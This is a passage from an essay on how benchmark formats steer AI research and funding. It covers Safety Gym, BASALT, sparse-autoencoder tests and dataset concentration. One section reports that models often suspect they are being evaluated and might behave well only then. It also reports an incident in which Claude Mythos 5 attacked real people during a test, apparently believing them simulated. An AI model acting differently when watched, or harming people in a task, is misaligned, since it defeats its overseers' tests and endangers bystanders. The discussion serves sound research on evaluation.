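and adjusts λ as it learns. With λ at 0, the straight route still wins, but its cost is over the limit, so the algorithm raises λ. At λ = 0.3 the routes score 13, 20.6 and 14, and the robot switches to the close one. The detour is safer still, but it earns no credit for that, because the benchmark asks only that the cost stay under 20.

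This format suits constrained optimisation because its tasks are constrained optimisation problems. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares its method with ten earlier ones on a successor suite, and all ten require the user to set a cost limit. Other kinds of method can also be tested in this format. *Safe CoR*, for instance, learns partly from expert demonstrations, but it too is judged on how often the robot enters a hazard or hits an obstacle. But the format probably did not create the preference for constrained optimisation. The underlying mathematics, constrained Markov decision processes, is much older, and Joshua Achiam, one of Safety Gym's creators, had already published a constrained learning method in 2017.

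A larger limitation is that someone must be able to program the cost function. If the designers of the boat race could have written down everything they wanted, they could have put it in the reward. Safety Gym assumes the harm has already been specified and tests how well an agent trades speed against it. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) kept the same formulation, and so did *CRAX* (2026), which penalizes robots for hitting obstacles, going too fast, rising too high, touching the ground with the wrong limb or leaving a permitted area. A simulator can measure all of these exactly, but it has no such measure for frightening a bystander or misleading a customer.

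Adding up costs can also hide how serious a harm is. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that an expected total does not distinguish rare, severe events from frequent, mild ones. A robot that brushes a hazard 20 separate times and one that stays in it for 20 steps in a row both have a cost of 20. They propose averaging the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps, which would be 1 for the first robot and 20 for the second. Their measure still requires a program that recognises an unsafe step.

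### Minecraft without a reward

BASALT, a contest at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2021 and 2022, removed the reward. Entrants had to build agents for four tasks in the game Minecraft: find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, pen some animals and build a village house. The organisers described each task in English and supplied recordings of people doing it. Human judges watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done better, and a rating system turned their choices into scores.

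The organisers of MineRL BASALT wanted to promote learning from human feedback. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) contrasts BASALT with its sister competition, MineRL Diamond, which had reward functions and restricted the methods entrants could use. BASALT allowed any method, and the organisers would retrain the leading agents with up to ten hours of live human feedback. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the top teams used the live feedback in the first year.

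The table shows the leading entries in both years and the two from 2022 that tried to learn from people's preferences. Scores are relative to the other entrants in the same year. The 2022 results come from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

| Team | Place | Score | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS, 2021 | 1st | 0.67 | Hand-written rules, an image classifier, and imitation for moving around |
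| Obsidian, 2021 | 2nd | 0.61 | Imitation of the recordings |
| NotYourRL, 2021 | 3rd | 0.55 | Imitation, after dropping a model of preferences |
| GoUp, 2022 | 1st | 0.73 | Scripts, object detectors and a fine-tuned Minecraft model |
| UniTeam, 2022 | 2nd | 0.13 | Copying actions from the most similar recorded moment |
| voggite, 2022 | 3rd | 0.06 | Imitation, with extra weight on rare actions |
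| KAIROS, 2022 | 9th | −0.36 | Imitation plus human preferences between videos |
| KABasalt, 2022 | 11th | −0.38 | Imitation plus a reward model based on preferences |

Removing the reward steered entrants away from ordinary reinforcement learning, but not towards the method the organisers had in mind. KAIROS won in 2021 with a set of rules and a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. For example, a script ended the episode when the classifier gave a high probability that the agent was in a cave. The next year KAIROS used an approach closer to what the organisers intended and came ninth, slightly below the simple imitation program the organisers had given everyone (−0.32). The rivals and starting materials had also changed, so the fall can't all be due to the method.

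In the 2021 BASALT competition, the team NotYourRL planned to learn a reward from human preferences but ran short of time, so it generated the preferences automatically, always ranking clips of people above clips of the agent. The resulting reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy but did not visibly improve the agent. Shah and colleagues suspect that BASALT's lack of a built-in reward discouraged people from entering, because they had no quick way to tell whether a change had helped. BASALT received 271 submissions that year, compared with 1,190 for Diamond.

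Whether the contest succeeded depends on what counts as feedback. Shah and colleagues include demonstrations, and by that definition every entry in the table used some. But the winning entries made almost no use of judgements of the agent's own behaviour, the kind of feedback that later shaped chatbots. The judges saw only the finished behaviour, so a script that built a good waterfall looked as good to them as an agent that had learned to build one.

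Milani and colleagues acknowledge the conflict between the contest's intent and its scoring. They allowed scripts but had five advisers each award $1,000 for interesting research, alongside $14,000 for the top three scores. UniTeam received two of the research awards, KABasalt two and KAIROS one. Open Philanthropy, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were among the 2021 sponsors. The format they funded was chosen to encourage a particular kind of research, but after two years most of the score prizes had gone to other kinds of work.

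### Sparse autoencoders and AxBench

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and for years they had few tests that could compare their methods with other approaches. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Each number usually helps represent many unrelated concepts, so researchers learn little from reading the list directly.

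A sparse autoencoder is a small network that translates the activations x into a much longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from z. Its training minimises

(error in rebuilding x)² + λ × (a penalty for entries in z that are not zero)

Researchers hope that each feature in a sparse autoencoder will stand for one concept. They usually have a language model label each feature from the texts that activate it. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up, which produced a chatbot that kept mentioning the bridge. But nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the features against. Developers often judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt the model's activations and how few features they needed to do it. Plain classifiers can't be scored this way because they don't rebuild activations.

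*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) sets tasks that simpler methods can also attempt. In the steering task, a model has to follow an instruction while working in a given concept. A language model rates how well the response includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is, each as 0, 1 or 2. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A single 0 makes the whole score 0, so a response that includes the concept but ignores the instruction gets no credit. In the detection task, a method has to tell whether a text contains the concept. Its score is the chance that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

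These are average results for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, on 500 concepts for most methods:

| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
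| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Even a program that only counts words scored 0.914 on detection. The last two rows suggest that many features had the wrong labels, since using examples to choose features closed most of the gap in detection, though it did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result. They also tested a method of their own, but prompting outperformed it too.

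### DeepMind changes its priorities

In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study their basic science. In 2025 the team gave this research lower priority, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained why in the team's own account.

The researchers wanted a practical task that could be described without mentioning interpretability, and chose detecting harmful requests. They trained detectors on some ways of disguising a request and tested them on others. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to the activations, was almost perfect even on the new disguises. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new disguises. Training the autoencoder further on chat data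 closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues write that this result alone would not have changed their plans. They also cite AxBench's findings on steering, a study of unlearning, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple baselines in detecting concepts. Two members of DeepMind's team co-wrote that last paper, so it was not fully independent. The team planned to work instead on comparing models with one another, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length. It speculated that the whole field was "somewhat over invested" in sparse autoencoders.

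Few cases in AI research document the link between tests and resources this well. The record includes statements of priorities from before and after the tests, and an explanation from the people who made the decision, who name the results that persuaded them. They don't say how many people changed projects, and they had other concerns, such as features that fail to activate when they should. The effect of format is less clear, because moving from reconstructing activations to detecting harmful requests allowed the winning classifiers to compete but also changed the problem. The case shows that tests can change what a company's researchers work on, and that it matters which competing methods a test allows.

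In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) reply that these tests measured the wrong use of sparse autoencoders. Steering, detection and unlearning all begin with a concept that the researcher has already named. They argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to finding concepts that nobody thought to ask about, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it plans a line of poetry. On this view, AxBench favours prompting and probes because it specifies the concept in advance.

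DeepMind's experience partly supports the argument. While preparing the test, the team found with sparse autoencoders that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. Cleaning the data removed a shortcut that might have misled the linear probes. But Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results when they looked for such flaws with simpler tools. A shared test of discovery would strengthen the argument, though it is harder to build because a grader can't check for a concept that nobody has specified.

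Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) continued work on the original tasks in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features by matching them to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA's score on AxBench, but not to prompting's. They consider prompting an arguably unfair rival because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Their own comparison also favours sparse autoencoders, because it keeps only the features that best match a tag, whereas AxBench fixed its concepts beforehand. Still, a good part of the fivefold difference in steering scores, which had looked like evidence against the method, seems to have come from the labels.

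### Scenarios that models recognise as tests

Current safety tests often place a language model in a staged scenario. The model might act as an agent at an invented company, with files to read, software to run and a chance to do something it shouldn't. Such a test works only if the model behaves as it would in real use, but recent models' output often includes statements that they suspect a test.

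*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure is lower, but its measure is stricter. Investigators used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model internally treated a situation as a test and that this affected a real choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). They found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

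cheema complains that Anthropic does not report how much the suspicion changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without that, a low rate of misconduct is hard to interpret. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of staged runs and suspects a test in 96% of them. The suspicion may make no difference, so that 2% is also a fair forecast for real work. But the model might behave perfectly whenever it is suspicious and misbehave in half of the other runs:

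0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02

This model would get the same test result, yet it would misbehave half of the time in real work, where it did not suspect a test. The 2017 gridworld could be used to distinguish such agents because its designers controlled whether the supervisor was present and ran both versions. Designers of a staged scenario lack that control because the model guesses for itself whether it is being tested.

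Suspecting a simulation can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation.

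That advice makes bad results usable but not good ones, and developers need good results before they release a model. This gives evaluators a reason to move effort from short, obviously artificial problems to scenarios that a model will take for real work. How much effort has moved is harder to measure. Rewriting the gridworld hazards as database and support work is a small example, and Anthropic's use of interpretability tools to check whether a model suspects a test is another response to the same problem. Realistic tests are expensive, since they may need software replicas like the ones that AI companies buy for training. Companies also have records of real use to copy from, which most academic groups lack, so the demand for realism probably favours companies. Money doesn't remove every limit on realism, though. The institute's July test had a live internet connection, so the model could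 reach people outside the test.

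## Evidence across the field, and rival explanations

A single case, such as BLEU in translation, can show that a format favoured one kind of method, but not how often this happens or whether formats matter more than computers, data or business plans. Some researchers have looked for patterns across many benchmarks.

### A few datasets from a few institutions

A format has more influence when most of a field uses it. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured how much researchers rely on the same datasets. They collected records of 4,384 datasets and 60,647 papers from Papers With Code, a catalogue created by Facebook researchers, and sorted the papers by task, such as face recognition. After cleaning the data, they could measure how concentrated dataset use was in 133 tasks.

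They used the Gini coefficient, which economists apply to incomes. With a correction for small samples, it is

G = (average difference in use between two datasets) / (2 × average use per dataset)

G is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. Suppose a task has four datasets, with 60, 25, 10 and 5 uses. The six pairs differ by 35, 50, 55, 15, 20 and 5 uses, or 30 on average. The datasets average 25 uses each, so G = 30/(2 × 25) = 0.6.

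By 2020 the median task had a G of 0.6. After allowing for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimate that G rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. It rose less in language tasks, where even the direction of the trend depended on the statistical model. Researchers also relied heavily on datasets made for other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on generating images tested their systems on data made for that purpose. Twelve institutions had introduced the datasets behind more than half of 43,140 recorded uses, or seven institutions if the count included two popular image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

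Koch and colleagues suggest that these institutions may shape what the field studies, but say that evidence for this is beyond the paper's scope. They do report that four of the eight leading face-recognition datasets, accounting for about a third of use, were funded only by companies, the US military or the Chinese government. Some of these funders had evidently chosen the problem before researchers competed on it, as DARPA had with its speech tests.

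The study measures use by dataset, so it counts CIFAR-10 and ImageNet separately even though both require one label per picture. The most common format in a task must have at least as large a share of use as the most popular dataset, so research is probably even more concentrated by format than these figures suggest.

### Changing the tasks changes the winner

Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, took the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks and asked which model would have won if the designers had chosen only some of them. There are

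(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70

ways to choose four tasks from eight. Six different models came first in at least one of these selections, and the order of the top three changed far more often.

A smaller example comes from Long Range Arena, which compares versions of the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, on long inputs:

| Tasks included in the average | First place |
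|---|---|
| All | BigBird |
| All except text classification | BigBird |
| All except document retrieval | BigBird |
| All except tracing paths in images | The standard Transformer |
| All except ListOps, which involves nested lists of numbers | Sparse Transformer |

Leaving out the nested-list task changes which design ranks first, even though a company choosing a design for long documents has little reason to care about that task. This is an effect of the benchmark's content, because every version averages accuracy in the same way.

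Dehghani and colleagues also describe effects of format. In research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, they cite a case where the same methods swapped places in the rankings under a different metric. They also note that seven of GLUE's nine tasks (they count eight in total) ask a system to compare two texts. This favours Transformers that read both texts together and can compare each word in one directly with each word in the other.

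That advantage can take too much computation to use outside the benchmark. Suppose a search engine has to match 1,000 questions with a million documents. A network that reads each question and document together must run a billion times. One that turns each text into a list of numbers separately needs only 1,001,000 runs, followed by quick comparisons between the lists. GLUE scores did not reflect this reduction in computation. Dehghani and colleagues think other equally sensible tasks might have encouraged work on convolutional networks for language, which resemble the networks that won ImageNet.

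Dehghani and colleagues checked papers with more than 500 citations on improving pretrained language models, and all of them used GLUE. But the researchers did not test their explanation by requiring every system to process the two texts separately. Transformers also came to dominate text generation, which often involves no second text to compare, so GLUE's format can't be the whole reason for their success.

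### Hardware, data, scale and strategy

Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are the main example. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors, chips originally designed for video games. Hooker also discusses capsule networks, a newer design whose operations run poorly on those chips.

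If hardware determines which methods win, a new kind of processor should help the same methods on many benchmarks at once, whatever their formats. This fits the 2010s, when neural networks took the lead in speech, vision and translation under three different scoring rules. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997. Statistical systems still led until the mid-2010s. BLEU was the usual score both before and after neural networks took over, so a change of format can't explain the switch.

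Hardware and research influence each other, however. *The Hardware Lottery* warns that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to pursue unusual ideas, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the warning to text diffusion, a rival to Transformers that lacks efficient hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also create a market for new chips by writing algorithms for them in advance. A benchmark could contribute to this cycle if chip designers plan for the methods it favours.

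Another possible explanation is the amount of training data. If this is right, the ranking should change with the number of training examples even when the test stays the same. But the amount of data can't explain everything, since AI companies chose Lean even though Rocq has more public proof files.

Returns to scale could move money towards a method that is currently losing. Suppose method A scores 80 and gains one point each time its computing power doubles, while method B scores 70 and gains four. B catches up after

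(80 − 70) / (4 − 1) ≈ 3.3 doublings

or about ten times the computing power. A funder who follows the leaderboard backs A, and one who expects computing to become much cheaper backs B. The format still matters here, because a contest with a strict computing limit, such as ARC Prize, might never let B catch up.

If company strategy is the main cause, companies that see the same scores should spend differently depending on their products. For example, after BERT did well on GLUE, Google used BERT in search, while OpenAI kept developing models that generate text.

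These explanations can all be partly true, but some comparisons would help to separate them:

| Explanation | What should move money to another method | A useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Posing or grading the same problems differently | The same methods and budgets in two formats |
| Hardware | A processor that makes another method cheap | Methods ranked by number of calculations and by running time |
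| Data | More examples that suit another method | The same test after training on small and large samples |
| Returns to scale | Evidence that another method gains more from extra computing | Funding for methods with equal scores but different rates of improvement |
| Company strategy | A change in what customers want | Companies with different products that see the same scores |

### No direct measurement of funding

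None of these studies links a benchmark's format directly to the funding of methods. Koch and colleagues count uses of datasets, Dehghani and colleagues re-rank models, and Hooker argues from history. Campolo (2025) says in *State-of-the-Art* that ranked contests gave researchers scientific and later financial motivation, but this claim applies to rankings in general, not to their format. The closest evidence still comes from single cases, such as DeepMind's account of why it gave less priority to sparse autoencoders.

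Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, adds that DARPA sometimes chose the winners of its contests for further grants and research contracts, so a good score could lead directly to funding. To learn whether the format mattered, a researcher would also need to know who would have won those grants under another scoring rule.

A benchmark that changes its format could provide a test. Suppose that after a contest replaces number answers with written proofs, the share of grants for proof-writing systems rises from 20% to 35%. In a similar field whose contest kept its old format, the share rises from 20% to 30%. Subtracting the second change from the first gives

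(35 − 20) − (30 − 20) = 5 percentage points

as the estimated effect of the format. This assumes that the two fields would otherwise have changed at the same rate. The researcher would need records of rejected proposals too, since the format may affect what people apply to do as well as what reviewers choose. Company budgets would be harder to study because few companies publish them by method.

### Fast progress and stable rankings

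Donoho argues that AI advanced so quickly because researchers combined shared data, shared code and contests with public scores. A researcher can download a rival's program, reproduce the result in minutes and start improving it. On this view, deep learning was not essential, since earlier contests had brought large improvements in recognising faces, fingerprints and speech with older technologies.

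Donoho thinks that if another design had won ImageNet in 2012, it could have taken deep learning's place, because investment would have followed and improved it. This defence of benchmarks therefore implies that a single contest can greatly influence funding. His claim about another design is an opinion, based partly on a later demonstration that a different architecture could have matched AlexNet's gain. Nobody entered such a system in 2012, and it might not have kept improving as neural networks did.

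In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts many of the criticisms of benchmarks, including that they give large companies an advantage. But he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because they worked even though researchers broke the statistical rules by repeatedly testing on the same public data. When researchers moved to new data, models' scores changed but their rankings mostly held. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10, which has tiny pictures in only ten categories, largely matches their order on ImageNet. The ranking also held on ImageNot, which uses deliberately different pictures.

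This is strong evidence against the claim that researchers merely memorised one test set, but weaker evidence against the claim that format steers research, because all three collections share the same format. Rankings often did change when researchers kept the problems and changed the format, as with multiple-choice and free answers.

Hardt also thinks that rankings have become less reliable for language models. One model may have seen more material resembling the test during training, which he would correct by training every model on the same relevant examples before testing it. Another difficulty is that many benchmarks now combine several tasks into one ranking. Suppose that models A and B take three tests, and the benchmark averages their places:

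| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |

A wins. Now two weaker models, C and D, enter. They come third and fourth on the first two tests, but on the third they finish between B and A:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
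| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

B now wins, though A's and B's answers are the same as before. This matters for funding because, as Hardt writes, technology executives quote benchmark scores to shareholders.

### Ideas that score badly at first

Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks have done much to improve AI's abilities. They worry about ideas that become useful only later, for a purpose nobody planned. They call this "exaptation", a term from biology for when a trait takes on a new use, as when bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the ear. An idea can't gain a second use if researchers abandon it first, and they think benchmarks make researchers more likely to do so by rewarding immediate gains.

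The LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory, illustrates the concern. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published it in 1997, but many researchers preferred support vector machines for the next decade. LSTMs later powered voice assistants. A new method also competes with rivals that have had years of tuning. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2023) describes a similar feedback loop, in which benchmarks and particular types of model reinforce each other.

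An obvious weakness of these examples is that all the ideas survived. Lotfi and colleagues also mention the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, which train one network to produce images and another to spot fakes. The paper did not claim better images than existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but the conference accepted it. That looks more like evidence that a good idea could be published without beating existing methods on benchmarks.

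Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite a study of 110,000 papers which found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing, but accept that computing costs, the organisation of the industry and agreement on effective methods contributed to this.

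Lotfi and colleagues worry that safety researchers will settle on convenient scores before checking that the scores track what people want. A photograph either contains a bird or doesn't, and the rules of Go are fixed before a game starts, but people have to decide what counts as aligned, interpretable or safe, and they disagree.

Fairness shows how such a disagreement can affect a scoring rule. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Alexandra Chouldechova, which can be illustrated with a program that predicts who will commit another crime:

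| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the program flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged people who don't reoffend | 10 | 4 |

In both groups, 80% of the program's flags are correct, and it flags 80% of the people who reoffend. By these measures it treats the groups equally, but it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in group A who don't reoffend (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5%). When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program can't make all three percentages equal across the groups. A benchmark designer has to decide which measures count, and that decision can determine which program ranks first.

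Lotfi and colleagues draw too sharp a contrast between ability and safety. Translation has no single right answer either, yet BLEU became its standard score. Some safety questions do have clear answers, such as whether an agent deleted a file it was told to keep. Their argument is most convincing for broad qualities like alignment, where funders have less reason to trust that a higher score means a better system. *Safetywashing* found a related problem with many safety scores, which mainly tracked general ability.

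### Remedies that people have tried

If benchmarks posed the same problems in several formats, funders could see when a ranking depends on the format. TruthfulQA offered two formats, but outside groups mostly used the one that software could grade. ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses for its games. A second format is probably more useful if the organisers run it themselves than if they leave the choice to developers.

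Theoretical results are less encouraging for benchmarks that change as models improve. Their designers repeatedly collect new examples that fool the current models, so the test should keep getting harder. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds. Changing the examples also doesn't change the benchmark's format.

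Other proposals concern publication. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences rank papers in several ways, for example once by novelty and once by benchmark results, and accept the best from each list. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* already judges papers on correctness and significance without requiring benchmark gains. In 2020 the language conference EMNLP told reviewers that failing to beat the best existing score was not a valid reason to reject a paper. Neither Lotfi and colleagues nor Dehghani and colleagues report whether these policies changed which methods researchers worked on. Freiesleben and Zezulka still describe the demand for record scores as the "iron rule" of machine learning.

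Lotfi and colleagues want long-term funding, with a time limit and a later review, for work that nobody can yet compare. They also favour some use of lotteries, in which reviewers would first reject weak proposals, then draw lots among those of nearly equal quality. A lottery could help if all the reviewers use benchmark scores as a shortcut, because adding reviewers would only repeat the same bias. Some research funders already use lotteries, but Lotfi and colleagues give no results on whether the winners do more original AI research.

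ARC Prize and BASALT have tried a cheaper approach, paying for interesting ideas as well as high scores. This can fund work that a leaderboard would miss, such as the Tiny Recursive Model, but the money still goes to people who have entered the contest or worked on its puzzles.

New benchmarks may also fail to attract users. In more than half of the tasks Koch and colleagues studied, at least 62.5% of the datasets in use had been made for that task, but researchers made heavier use of datasets borrowed from other tasks. Koch and colleagues welcome the track for dataset papers that the NeurIPS conference opened in 2021, but doubt that such rewards will be enough. They also want substantial funding for people at poorer institutions to build good datasets.
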